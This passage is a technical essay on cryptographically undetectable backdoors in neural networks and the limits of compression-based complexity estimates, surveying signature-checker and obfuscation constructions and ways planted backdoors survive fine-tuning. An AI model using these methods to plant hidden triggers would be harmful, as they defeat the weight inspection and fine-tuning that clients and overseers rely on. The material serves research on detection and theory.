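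Anyone who reads the weights can detect the construction, because ordinary training would produce neither the signature checker nor the part that switches between its result and the original answer. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a lattice-based signature scheme can fit into four layers, so adding it to a network of four or more layers need not increase the depth. They say the result looks more natural, but they have no proof that it is undetectable.

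They also considered obfuscating the network and concluded that iO is too weak to make this backdoor undetectable to an examiner who reads the weights. iO guarantees indistinguishability only for programs that compute the same function. The backdoored and clean models compute different functions because valid signatures exist, even though nobody can find them without the key.

### Making the honest model unreadable too

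Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the generator check. Their backdoored circuit changes its answer only if one part of the input is a seed for a stored string and another part is a valid signature. When the stored string is random, no seed exists, so the circuit computes the same function as the clean one and iO applies. Replacing the random string with $G(s)$ makes the backdoor work, and the security of the generator hides the change. The argument is the same as for "return 0", with the trained classifier in place of that program.

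The signature is still necessary because every backdoored input contains the same seed, so one example would reveal it. For a classifier, the seed and the signature go into the least significant bits of the input, which barely affect its values.

The honest procedure must also change. The developer trains a network in the usual way, converts it to a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The backdooring provider does the same but adds the check before obfuscating. If one-way functions and iO exist, the two resulting networks are indistinguishable to an examiner who reads every weight, and the backdoor is non-replicable. The proof compares the clean circuit with a longer one, so the honest developer must also pad the clean circuit to the length of the backdoored one, a step the proof leaves out.

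Converting the obfuscated circuit back into a network adds further computation. Networks of this type compute continuous functions, so they can't extract the individual bits of a number exactly when it lies close to a rounding boundary. The construction therefore makes slightly shifted copies of the input, runs the circuit on each and takes the median of the outputs. For $n$ inputs this takes $2n+1$ copies of the circuit, or 1,569 for an image of 784 pixels.

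Goldwasser and colleagues had asked whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and undetectable to somebody reading the weights. The new construction has both properties, but its training procedure is hardly natural. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models must also contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them more contrived than ordinary networks, and that the method is far from practical. Goldwasser and colleagues had raised a similar objection to earlier work by Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon. In that work, an obfuscated model gets the training data right and everything else wrong, yet nobody can efficiently distinguish it from one that generalises well.

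Kalavasis and colleagues argue that developers have good reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and training data. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code rather than source code. But machine code is only an informal kind of obfuscation, and the theorem would not cover a client who insists on receiving the unmodified trained network. They leave open whether something weaker than iO would be enough. They also apply the idea to language models in theory.

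The objection is strong against the claim that a backdoored network could pass as an ordinary trained one. It matters less for complexity, because the difference between the constant and trigger programs is already hidden without any obfuscation.

### A bound from above only

Each program with the 10-megabyte table is a little over 80 million bits long, so the complexity of the function it computes is at most that, whether or not the stored string has a seed.

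No fast method can reliably improve on this upper bound. A fast method that never returned less than the true complexity would have to return about 80 million bits or more on a trigger program. If it often returned much less on constant programs, comparing its result with a threshold would separate the two kinds, which no fast method can do. So it must also return about 80 million bits on nearly all constant programs, although a few dozen bits are enough to describe their function.

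A fast method that never overestimated complexity would instead underestimate it on nearly all trigger programs. It could return at most a few dozen bits on constant programs, so it would return about the same on those trigger programs, whose true complexity is 80 million bits.

An examiner with enough time to try all $2^{128}$ seeds could determine whether the program is constant and, if so, replace it with "return 0". Otherwise, the examiner may have only long or unreadable programs for a function that a very short program could compute. The length of those programs gives an upper bound on the function's complexity but no lower bound.

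## What compression and weight statistics reveal about a function's complexity

People usually estimate a network's complexity by trying to compress its weights. If the compressed file and the decompressor together take up a million bits, the weights have a description of about a million bits, and so does the function that the network computes. Weights made from a short secret have structure even when compression fails, so some researchers are wrong to treat all weights that will not compress as unstructured.

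### A compressor is a distinguisher

A lossless compressor must give different files different outputs, or the originals could not be recovered. The counting argument that limits how many files have short programs therefore applies to compressors too, and fewer than one in $2^{39}$ files of a given length can shrink by 40 bits or more. Any compressor has less than a one in 500 billion chance of shrinking a file of fair coin flips by that much.

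Now suppose that a fast compressor shortened one in every thousand seeded weight files by 40 bits or more. Anyone could use it to attack the generator, by compressing a file of unknown origin and answering "planted" whenever the saving reached 40 bits. The advantage would be at least

$$\frac{1}{1000}-2^{-39},$$

for a few seconds of work. If the generator is secure, a fast compressor practically never saves 40 bits on a seeded file, although someone with the seed can save almost 8 million.

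The proof uses only the compressor's speed and the length of its output, so it holds even if decompression takes years. Trying many compressors doesn't help much. An examiner who runs 1,024 of them and keeps the smallest output needs a saving of 50 bits instead of 40 to be equally sure.

Entropy coding, which gives short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones, is lossless, so the proof applies to it directly. Three other common methods discard information. Quantising rounds the weights to fewer bits, pruning sets small weights to zero, and low-rank factoring replaces a matrix with the product of two thinner ones. These methods can shrink any file, even a random one, so an argument that counts outputs doesn't apply to them.

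An examiner can test compression methods as developers do, by shrinking the network, running it on test inputs, and recording its new size and how much its outputs have changed. This procedure is a fast program, so its results can't differ noticeably between seeded and truly random weights. Pruning 90% of a seeded layer must therefore damage its outputs about as much as pruning 90% of a random one. For the same reason, low-rank factoring works about as poorly on matrices with a hidden shorter circuit as on random matrices.

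### Compressors that learn to predict

A learned compressor predicts each bit from the bits before it. We can measure its success by the winnings of a gambler who starts with one coin and uses its predictions to bet on every bit. If the predictor gave probability $p$ to the bit that came next, the gambler's capital is multiplied by $2p$. A capital of $2^k$ after $n$ bits corresponds to a compressed file of about $n-k$ bits. On fair coin flips, the chance of ending with $2^{40}$ coins or more is at most $2^{-40}$, so a predictor that often reached that amount on seeded files would break the generator.

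*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) compares two measures of how much information an infinite sequence contains per bit. One uses the shortest programs that print the beginning of the sequence in polynomial time, and the other uses the best polynomial-time betting strategy. The paper proves that if one-way functions exist, there is an efficient way to generate sequences on which the betting measure is almost always higher by a fixed amount. This gap can be made close to 1, so a sequence can contain almost no information per bit when measured by its shortest programs but almost a full bit when measured by any efficient predictor.

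The two measures agree when computing time is unlimited, and also when the only limit is polynomial memory. Nandakumar and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that a gap of this kind implies a weaker type of one-way function, which is hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths but perhaps not at every length.

### Gaussian weights

Most developers draw initial weights from a Gaussian distribution, and a file of such weights can be compressed even though they are random. Suppose a million weights have standard deviation 1, and a program rounds them to multiples of 1/32 and stores each in 8 bits. Values near zero are far more common than values near 4, so an entropy coder needs only about 7.05 bits per weight. This saves about 950,000 bits, or 12% of the file, so a saving of that size on such a file is not evidence of structure.

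The right comparison is with the ideal code for that kind of noise. If the honest distribution $D$ produces the file $x$ with probability $D(x)$, the ideal code takes $\log_2(1/D(x))$ bits. Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, gives a short proof that for any distribution and any $\Delta\ge 0$,

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\Bigl[K(x)<\log_2\tfrac{1}{D(x)}-\Delta\Bigr]\le 2^{-\Delta}.$$

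Here $K$ counts only self-delimiting programs, so no program is the beginning of another. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of $2^{-K(x)}$ over all files is therefore at most 1. If $K(x)$ is more than $\Delta$ bits shorter than the ideal code length for $x$, then $D(x)<2^{-\Delta}\,2^{-K(x)}$. Summing over all such files shows that their total probability under $D$ is at most $2^{-\Delta}$.

An examiner can easily calculate the ideal compressed length of a file of Gaussian weights, because the file's probability is the product of its weights' probabilities. The distinguisher outputs "planted" when a compressor beats that length by at least 40 bits, which happens for less than one in a trillion files of true Gaussian noise. A fast compressor that regularly found even 40 of the bits that knowing a pancake key saves would therefore distinguish the rows from Gaussian noise, which the lattice assumption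 rules out for large enough keys.

### One-way functions and the measurement of complexity

Liu and Pass showed that one-way functions exist if and only if the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity $K^t$ is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial $p$, every efficient algorithm gives the wrong value for at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of $n$-bit strings once $n$ is large enough. The result holds for any polynomial time limit $t(n) \geq (1+\varepsilon)n$, where $\varepsilon$ is a positive constant.

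The fraction has to be small because an algorithm that always outputs the string's length is almost right for nearly all strings. Fewer than one string in $n^d$ has a complexity more than $d\log_2 n$ below its length. The theorem also covers algorithms that only have to come within $d\log_2 n$ bits of the true complexity. For 8-million-bit files and $d=2$, that margin is 46 bits.

To get a one-way function from the hardness of $K^t$, Liu and Pass define a function whose input is a number $\ell$ and a program. It runs the first $\ell$ bits of the program for $t$ steps and outputs $\ell$ together with whatever the program printed. Inverting this function on $(\ell,x)$ means finding a program of length $\ell$ that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. Anyone who could do that could compute $K^t(x)$ by trying $\ell=1,2,3$ and so on until one worked. So if $K^t$ is hard to compute, the function is hard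 to invert at least some of the time, and a standard method turns it into a fully one-way function.

An inverter is only guaranteed to work on most outputs of the function, and these are not uniformly random strings. But every string has a program at most a constant number of bits longer than itself, so the function produces each string at least roughly $1/n$ times as often as coin flips would. An inverter that rarely fails on the function's outputs therefore can't fail on many random strings.

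The other direction is harder to prove. An algorithm that computed $K^t$ correctly on every string would break any generator, since generated strings have low complexity and random ones almost never do. But an algorithm that rarely errs might err on exactly the generated strings. A 256-bit seed produces at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible 8,000,000-bit files, so the algorithm could be wrong on every generated file and still be correct on almost all files.

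Liu and Pass avoid this problem with a generator that stretches its seed by only $O(\log n)$ bits and loses only $O(\log n)$ bits of entropy. Its outputs therefore make up at least a $1/n^c$ fraction of all strings, for some constant $c$. An algorithm that errs on a smaller fraction of strings must be right on many of these outputs, so comparing its answers with a threshold distinguishes the generator's outputs from random strings.

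Their theorem is about strings that are only a few dozen bits simpler than they look, while Zimand considers savings on the scale of the seeded file. His target for a compressor is to come within $c\log^2 n$ bits of the shortest program, for some constant $c$. He proves that one-way functions exist if and only if an efficient algorithm can generate files on which every efficient compressor misses this target more than 1% of the time.

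To produce each hard file, the procedure flips a coin. On heads, it prints $n$ random bits, and on tails, it uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch a seed of at most $n^{1/3}$ bits to length $n$. For a file of 8 million bits, the seed has at most 200 bits. A compressor that nearly always came close to the shortest program would shrink the pseudorandom files to less than $\sqrt n$ bits, about 2,800, and leave the random ones near full length. In the proof, even a compressor that just meets the target shrinks at least 57% of the pseudorandom files below that threshold but only about 45% of the random ones, and this difference is more than enough to break the generator.

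Conversely, if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could estimate the probability that any given efficient procedure would produce a given file. For most files, the negative logarithm of that probability is close to the file's complexity, and Bauwens and Zimand showed how to compress a file almost optimally given a good estimate of its complexity. So without one-way functions, there would be nearly optimal compressors for every kind of file that a computer can efficiently generate, on average and at infinitely many file lengths.

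These theorems do not settle anything about a single network, because for any one file there is a fast program that compresses it perfectly by having the short description built in and printing it when it receives that file. The theorems also concern particular sources of files, which are fair coin flips in Liu and Pass and a mixture designed for the proof in Zimand. Neither result shows that the files a training run produces are hard to compress well, or that a network has a shorter description when no known compressor can shrink its weights.

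### Complexity judged from outputs

An examiner can also ignore the weights and instead compress a list of the function's outputs on many inputs. The advantage is that two networks with the same behaviour get the same score, even if their weights differ.

A compressor can fail to shorten data that a short program generates, as the standard cipher AES-128 shows. AES-128 uses a 128-bit key to turn one 128-bit block into another. Encrypting the numbers from 0 to $2^{20}-1$ under a fixed key and keeping only the first bit of each result gives a list of 1,048,576 bits, or 128 kilobytes. A Lempel–Ziv compressor, the type behind gzip, replaces passages that have occurred before with references to them. It should not be able to shorten this list, because a saving of 40 bits would be an attack on AES, and the best published attack on the full cipher is only a few times faster than trying all $2^{128}$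 keys. Yet the key and a program of at most a few kilobytes reproduce the whole list. A 4-kilobyte program would be 1/32 of the list's length.

A network can compute this function, since networks can reproduce any circuit. If somebody built one with a recognisable copy of the AES circuit in its layers, a person reading the weights could find the key and see that the function was simple, even though this is not apparent from its outputs. The padded program that always outputs zero is the opposite case, because its outputs look simple but its code does not.

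Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, cite a 2019 paper by Valle-Pérez and colleagues for the claim that networks favour simple functions. In its main illustration, the 2019 paper applied a Lempel–Ziv measure to the 128 outputs of functions with seven yes-or-no inputs. A list of 128 bits is too short to hide a 128-bit key, so the cryptographic objection does not apply there. It begins to matter when the list of outputs is much longer than a secure key.

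Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich proved a more general limit in *Natural Proofs* (1994). They considered tests that receive the complete truth table of a function, meaning its output on every one of its $2^n$ inputs. They wanted to explain why researchers had failed to prove that certain problems need large circuits, which is the usual route towards showing that P differs from NP. Many of the existing proofs relied on a property of truth tables with three features:

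- a program can check the property in time polynomial in the length of the table;
- a reasonable share of all functions, at least one in some power of the table's length, have it;
- no function with a small circuit has it.

Such a property would break pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function has a small circuit for each key, so it never has the property, while a truly random function has it fairly often. An attacker would write out the function's table, check for the property, and conclude that the function was random if it had it. The check takes a long time compared with $n$, but the designer can choose a key long enough that breaking the function should take longer still. This argument needs a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions, because the pseudorandom functions must resist attacks that take much longer than polynomial time.

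Under that assumption, no fast test can examine a function's full table of inputs and outputs and certify, for a fair share of functions, that a large circuit is necessary. This limit also applies to compression, so a function may have a very small circuit even if a compressor fails to shrink its table.

### Four cases

A single linear layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 8-bit weights has 8 million bits of weights. Because the layer is linear, its function is as complex as its weights.

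| Weights | Function | Example | Size after a good compressor | Shortest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressible | Simple | Every weight is 1 | A few hundred bits | A few hundred bits |
| Compressible | Complex | 1% of the weights are random, the rest are zero | About 160,000 bits | About 160,000 bits |
| Incompressible | Simple | A secure generator stretched a 256-bit seed | 8 million bits | A few thousand bits |
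| Incompressible | Complex | Coin flips set every bit | 8 million bits | About 8 million bits |

The sparse layer needs about 81,000 bits for the positions of its non-zero weights and 80,000 for their values. It compresses fifty-fold but is still far from simple, so the compression ratio is a poor measure of complexity. The compressed size is the relevant measure, and the function's complexity cannot exceed that size plus the size of the decompressor.

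A fast examiner cannot tell the last two rows apart. Compressing a layer proves an upper bound on the function's complexity, but failing to compress it proves nothing, because the layer could belong in either row. Failure can still be evidence when the examiner knows where the weights came from. If the examiner generated the weights by flipping coins, the counting argument gives a lower bound that holds with near certainty, and running a compressor adds nothing to it.

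### Estimates in recent papers

Several papers from 2024 to 2026 track the complexity of weights during training. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues round each weight to a fixed number of bits, usually eight, and split the bits into planes, so that one plane holds the leading bit of every weight, the next holds the second bit, and so on. They cut each plane into 4-by-4 squares and look up the complexity of each square in a table. The table comes from simulating large numbers of tiny computing machines, and a square that many machines print counts as simple. To score a plane, they take each distinct square, add its table value to the logarithm of the number of times it occurs, and sum the results. They then divide by the score of a random file to get a percentage, where 100% means the plane looks random.

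They applied this to 100 pretrained image models with 1 million to 100 million weights. The planes with the leading bits scored below 100%, and the lower planes scored about 100%. In five models that they split into 16 planes, the reduction was concentrated in the top five planes. They infer that the lower planes may contain no useful algorithmic information and that developers can discard them.

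A plane of seeded bits would also score 100%, so the score alone doesn't support that inference. The team got better, more direct evidence by rounding the five models' weights to between one and eight bits. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation images did not fall much until they went below four to six bits. This shows which bits matter for ordinary images, whether or not the discarded bits had a pattern.

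The score also leaves out the order of the squares, so it is not the length of any code. In a random plane of a billion bits, each of the 65,536 possible squares occurs about 950 times and adds only its table value plus about 10 bits to the score. For the total to reach a billion, the table would have to give more than 15,000 bits to a 16-bit square. The score of a large random file therefore falls far below its true complexity, and a low score, unlike a small compressed file, does not prove that a short description exists. Once all the squares have appeared, only the repeat counts keep changing, a problem Bakhtiarifard and colleagues describe as saturation. They compare scores with those of random files of the same size, which makes the score a statistical test of visible pattern.

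In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025), Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues used the same kind of table on networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They trained small networks of five sizes on images of handwritten digits, 200 times per size, and compared the score with the training loss. In the smallest networks, the score's correlation with the loss was between 0.72 and 0.81, against 0.45 to 0.53 for ordinary entropy. In the largest, it was 0.91, against 0.85 to 0.87 for entropy. They read the results as evidence that learning is a form of compression.

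Their control experiment weakens that reading. They trained a network on random inputs with random labels, so it could learn only the individual examples. The score still fell along with the loss, with a correlation between 0.72 and 0.77, and entropy tracked the loss slightly better. Sakabe and colleagues take the fact that their score no longer beat entropy as a sign that it responds to real structure. But since the score also fell during training on pure noise, a fall by itself is not evidence that the network has found a simple rule.

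Different estimators also disagree about the same weights. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues trained four networks on Fashion-MNIST with increasing amounts of data. Their estimator's score fell as test accuracy rose, but neither gzip nor the older method, which keeps only the signs of the weights, showed a meaningful connection with learning.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) found a similar disagreement in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and begins to get new examples right only after a long period of no visible progress. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 and compressed the raw weights with bzip2. The compressed size stayed almost flat throughout training.

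They then removed detail before compressing. A search procedure tried different levels of rounding and low-rank factoring, kept only the versions whose loss differed from the original's by less than a set amount, and ran bzip2 on those. The compressed sizes were 30 to 40 times smaller than with simple methods. In networks that eventually generalised, the compressed size rose while the network memorised and fell as it generalised. Rounding without factoring gave sizes about twice as large and did not show the rise and fall in some tasks.

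In this everyday case, one compressor fails where a better one succeeds, with no cryptography involved. The smaller files are genuine codes, so their sizes are upper bounds on the complexity of the simplified network, though not of the original. The main plots allow the loss to change by up to 1, enough to reduce the typical probability of the right answer from near 100% to about 37%. The pattern held at the other tolerances the team tried.

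### What training does to the shortest description

All these papers assume that initial weights are highly complex. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues say that random initial weights lack structure and so cannot be compressed. But standard software generates these weights from a short seed, as in the seeded file, so the weights' estimated complexity is high only because the estimators can't recover the seed.

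The grokking experiments show how far the two quantities can differ. The data are all 12,769 sums or products modulo 113. Recording which fifth was used for training would take about 9,200 bits, even if the choice was truly random. A program that contains this choice, the seed and the training procedure can rerun the experiment and print the weights at any step, if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. Written compactly, the program might take a few tens of thousands of bits. The shortest description of the weights is therefore at most about that long throughout training, both when the network memorises and when it generalises.

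So the compressed size in these experiments depends on how much regularity a particular method can find. It may well be more useful than Kolmogorov complexity to a developer who wants to shrink a model or predict how well it will do on new data, but it can rise and fall while Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes.

*Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* avoids part of the difficulty by imposing structure on the weights throughout training. According to Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, this makes the finished model compressible without loss of performance. The developer chooses the code in advance, so nobody has to search for it afterwards.

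### The case against simplicity estimates

The argument that weight-based estimates are unreliable, and that claims of simplicity bias built on them are too, can be set out as follows:

1. A practical estimate of complexity is a number that a fast program computes from the weights or from a list of outputs.
2. If one-way functions exist, some simple functions have weights and outputs that no fast program can tell from those of complex functions.
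3. No practical estimate can therefore separate simple functions from complex ones in general.
4. People who claim that training has a simplicity bias take a low or falling estimate as evidence that it favours functions with short programs.
5. The evidence supports the claim only if the estimate misses little in the networks concerned, or misses about the same amount in all of them.

The argument's only unproved mathematical assumption is that one-way functions exist. The disagreement is about whether ordinary networks meet the condition in its last step.

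One reply is that ordinary training is not adversarial, since nobody chooses a key and gradient descent only follows the slope of the loss. The constructions in the cryptographic papers all need a provider who plants the structure. It is therefore unlikely that a typical trained network has a hidden description thousands of times shorter than its compressed file, apart from descriptions that rerun the training. The argument does not help a buyer who receives weights from an untrusted provider, and it leaves open whether training could produce such structure by itself.

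Another reply is that researchers mostly compare networks with one another, so a constant error would cancel out. Suppose a compressor reduces network A to 6 million bits and network B to 2 million. This proves that B has a description of 2 million bits, but not that B is simpler, because A may also have a description that short. For two networks of the same size that the same team trained in the same way, it is reasonable to expect the compressor to miss about as much in each. There is less reason to expect this across different architectures or training methods, where one network's regularities may suit the compressor better. The disagreement between gzip and the bit-plane score shows that the choice of estimator can determine whether a trend appears.

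Generalisation bounds escape the problem. They limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, and DeMoss and colleagues use one of the form

$$R\le\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{K+2\log K+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the error on $n$ training examples, $R$ is the expected error on new ones, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The formula contains the Kolmogorov complexity, but replacing it with the length of any code that somebody has actually found only makes the right-hand side larger. The bound remains true whatever shorter descriptions may be hidden in the weights.

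Suppose the seeded network was trained on a million examples. An examiner without the seed must use 8 million bits, which makes the square root in the bound about 2. An examiner with the seed can use 3,000 bits, which makes it about 0.04. Both bounds are correct, but the first is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Useless bounds are common even without hidden structure. With about 2,550 training equations, the bound is informative only if a grokking network can be described in under roughly 5,100 bits, or 640 bytes. DeMoss and colleagues report that none of their models compressed that far. They note that others have obtained meaningful bounds for large language models by training them to be highly compressible from the start.

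*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a bound of the same type based on weight norm. The proof encodes a network by listing its non-zero weights, which takes about $N\log_2 N$ bits if the weights have a total size of $N$ in units of their precision. This is also an explicit code, so its length gives a valid upper bound on the function's complexity. A small norm therefore shows that the function is fairly simple, but a large norm doesn't show whether it is simple or complex.

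The same paper proves that, in the limit of very complex tasks, the network that minimises training loss plus a suitable penalty on weight norm compresses the data almost as well as the best program. The result covers looped networks, which can run any program, and applies only to the global optimum. The paper does not analyse whether training reaches that optimum, so its support for a simplicity bias depends on ideal training.

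For some data, no efficient training method can find the shortest program that fits. If half of the million AES output bits are used as training examples, a short program fits them exactly and predicts the other half perfectly, so a method that favoured the shortest program would learn the cipher. But any efficient method that predicted the other half noticeably better than chance would be an attack on AES. Training can therefore favour only those simple functions whose simplicity an efficient procedure can detect. A network that memorises the training bits and does no better than guessing on the rest is doing as well as any efficient learner could, even though a program of a few kilobytes explains all the data.

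## Whether the results apply to networks trained by gradient descent

In the white-box constructions with random first layers, the provider tampers only with numbers that an honest provider would have drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and training never changes those numbers. Most developers instead train every layer. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them to reduce the loss, so the final weights depend on the starting weights, the data and the order of the examples, and nobody has a formula for their distribution.

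The definition of undetectability doesn't require a formula for the distribution of trained weights, because it compares the backdooring procedure with whatever the honest procedure outputs. The proofs are harder to adapt, because each one replaces honest random numbers with planted ones and assumes that the two look alike. Cryptographers have studied such assumptions for uniform bits, Gaussian vectors and random graphs, but not for the weights of a trained image classifier. An examiner may be able to detect an edit to a finished network because it disturbs a property that training always produces. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning the training data, a common way to plant backdoors, would fail their definition, because spectral tests can already detect it. Bogdanov and colleagues describe 2026 papers that claim extensions to pre-trained image classifiers, with computational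 or empirical guarantees instead of statistical ones.

### Training from planted weights

A provider doesn't need the missing formula if it plants the structure before training. Suppose the provider draws planted starting weights and then trains every layer with an honest, efficient algorithm $T$ that doesn't use the key. The security argument for the pancake network, where training changes only the output layer, still applies because it requires only that training be efficient.

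If a fast distinguisher $D$ could separate finished networks that grew from planted weights from those that grew from clean ones, anyone could test starting weights $w$ of unknown origin by training them and giving the result to $D$:

$$D'(w)=D(T(w)).$$

The distinguisher $D'$ has the same advantage as $D$ and takes one training run longer, so it still runs in polynomial time. If the starting weights are computationally indistinguishable, $D'$ can't exist, and so neither can $D$.

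The argument covers any efficient processing that doesn't use the key, including fine-tuning by the client, rounding and pruning. Starting from planted weights can't noticeably lower the network's accuracy, because measuring the accuracy would then distinguish planted weights from clean ones. The reference distribution is whatever the same training produces from clean weights, and the argument doesn't require an explicit description of it. If the planted and clean starting weights are statistically close, the processing $T$ can take any amount of time, since no processing increases statistical distance.

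For a real network, the running time of $T$ matters because $D'$ takes at least as long. A large training run may take $10^{25}$ operations, or about $2^{83}$. If the planted weights are secure only against attacks of up to $2^{80}$ steps, the argument gives no guarantee about the finished network. If they are secure up to $2^{128}$ steps, it still rules out every feasible distinguisher.

### Whether the key still works

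The planted effect may disappear during training even though the undetectability remains. The pancake backdoor works only if every row's projection on the key stays close to a half-integer. Training that changes a row by a vector $\Delta$ shifts the projection by $\langle\Delta,k\rangle$. In the earlier example, with 1,024 inputs and a key of length 11.3, a row has length 32. If training changes it by 1% of its length in a random direction, the projection typically shifts by 0.11. Adding the key still reverses the features, but on average at only 78% of their original strength. After a 3% change this falls to 10%, and adding the key has little more effect than adding a random vector of the same length.

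The hidden simplicity also shrinks as training changes the rows. Before training, the key saves 19 bits per row. After a row changes by 1%, the key saves about one bit, and after 3%, about 0.015 bits. At 3%, the total saving over 10,000 rows is roughly 150 bits, less than the 1,344 bits needed to write down the key. How far the rows move depends on the network's width, the learning rate and the length of training.

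Goldwasser and colleagues give a construction that gradient descent can't alter. It applies to networks of perceptrons, units that output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The provider places three copies of the network in parallel on the same input and adds a unit that takes a majority vote, outputting 1 if the three results sum to at least $3/2$. The new network computes the same function as the original, with one extra layer and about three times as many weights.

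Changing any single weight leaves the output the same on every input. A weight inside one copy can affect only that copy's result, and the other two outvote it. The voting unit always receives three equal results, so its output stays the same if its threshold is moved anywhere between 0 and 3, or if any one of its three coefficients, normally 1, is changed to any value above $-1/2$. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is therefore zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss is also zero, so gradient descent never moves the weights.

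This result is weaker than it may seem. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere even without the copies, which is one reason developers train smoother units. Anyone who read the weights would notice three identical copies, and a client who tried to fine-tune the network would notice that the loss never changed.

The signature backdoor survives fine-tuning in a less conspicuous way. The checker's output is negative on any input without a valid signature, so if a ReLU or a threshold comes next, the gradient of the loss with respect to the checker's weights is zero. Fine-tuning data practically never contain a valid signature, since nobody can produce one without the signing key, so fine-tuning does not change the checker.

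Random features have no dormant part of this kind, because every first-layer weight affects the output on almost every input. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in random features can both be white-box undetectable and persist when gradient descent trains all the layers.

### Rules hidden in the data

Hidden simplicity can also enter a network through its training data, without anyone tampering with the weights. The argument about planted starting weights also applies to planted labels. If the labels come from a secure cipher with an unknown key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the trained network from one trained on random labels. Yet a short program containing the key can regenerate the labels, rerun the training and print the weights.

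In this example, the trained network gets its hidden simplicity from the data, and gradient descent does not discover the rule. More generally, *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) concludes that if gradient descent always found the network that best fits the data, it could learn every function computable in polynomial time, which is impossible if one-way functions exist.

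Gradient descent also has trouble learning some rules that other methods learn easily. The standard example is a parity, whose value depends on whether the number of ones in a secret subset of the input bits is odd or even. Each labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so with 100 input bits, Gaussian elimination can find the subset from a little over 100 examples.

A statistical-query method, which uses only averages over the data, would need far more work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why with a counting argument. The $2^d$ possible parities of $d$ bits are uncorrelated, so the squares of a bounded query's correlations with them sum to at most 1. At most $1/\tau^2$ parities can therefore have a correlation of $\tau$ or more with the query. With 100 bits and averages accurate to 0.001, one query can test at most a million of the roughly $10^{30}$ parities,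 so finding the right one takes around $10^{24}$ queries.

Gradient descent resembles a statistical-query method because each step uses an average of gradients over examples. But the statistical-query bound allows the errors in these averages to be adversarial, while the errors in real training come from random sampling. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out another weakness. The bound only shows that every algorithm fails on some parity, whereas in practice standard training fails even on the parity of all the bits, which involves no secret. No theorem can show that one fixed function is hard for every algorithm, since an algorithm could have the function built in.

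They therefore prove a result about a common kind of network, with one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian starting weights. Such a network needs only $s+1$ hidden units to compute a parity of $s$ bits exactly. The training algorithm is gradient descent with a little random noise at each step. On their scale, a perfect network has a loss of −1 and a useless one has a loss of 0. Unless the width, the noise or the number of steps is exponentially large in $s$, the loss almost certainly stays within $e^{-s/18}$ of zero, which is less than $10^{-24}$ for 1,000 bits.

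Training fails because the gradients are too small. A hidden unit's gradient depends on how strongly the set of inputs that activate it correlates with the parity. Shoshani and Shamir show that for random weights and a parity of $s$ bits, the average squared correlation is below $6e^{-s/4}$. For a parity of 100 bits, a typical correlation is therefore less than one in 100,000, and noise mostly determines how the weights move. The constants in the theorem are loose, so at ordinary settings it applies only to parities of several hundred bits or more.

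Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, remove the artificial noise and study standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example. The inputs are Gaussian vectors $x$ and the label is $\sin\langle u,x\rangle$, where $u$ is a secret vector of length $\sqrt d$. The labels cycle as the input moves along $u$, much like those in a noiseless continuous learning-with-errors sample. Other algorithms learn this rule efficiently.

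A two-layer network trained this way makes almost no progress in the first $e^{d^{1/3}}$ steps, even if every hidden unit computes a sine. The average gradient is exponentially small unless a unit's weights already point towards $u$, and random weights in $d$ dimensions are almost at right angles to it. With $d = 1000$, the guarantee covers only about 22,000 steps, although the proof works with any exponent below one half in place of $1/3$. The theorem also assumes a small learning rate and a simplified loss.

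### Networks built to learn anything

These failures depend on the network as well as on the training method. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) constructs networks on which SGD can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. The builder chooses the connections and starting weights without knowing which function the network will have to learn. Training on one example at a time then makes the network carry out the chosen algorithm. With Gaussian elimination, for example, the network learns parities. This still works with moderate noise in the gradients.

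With the same amount of noise, gradient descent on the full data distribution can't learn parities, whatever its starting weights. Abbe and Sandon trace this to what they call cross-predictability, which measures how well one randomly chosen function from a class predicts another. For products of $k$ out of $n$ input signs, cross-predictability is about $1/\binom{n}{k}$. Noisy full-batch gradient descent can learn such products efficiently only if $k$ stays fixed as $n$ grows.

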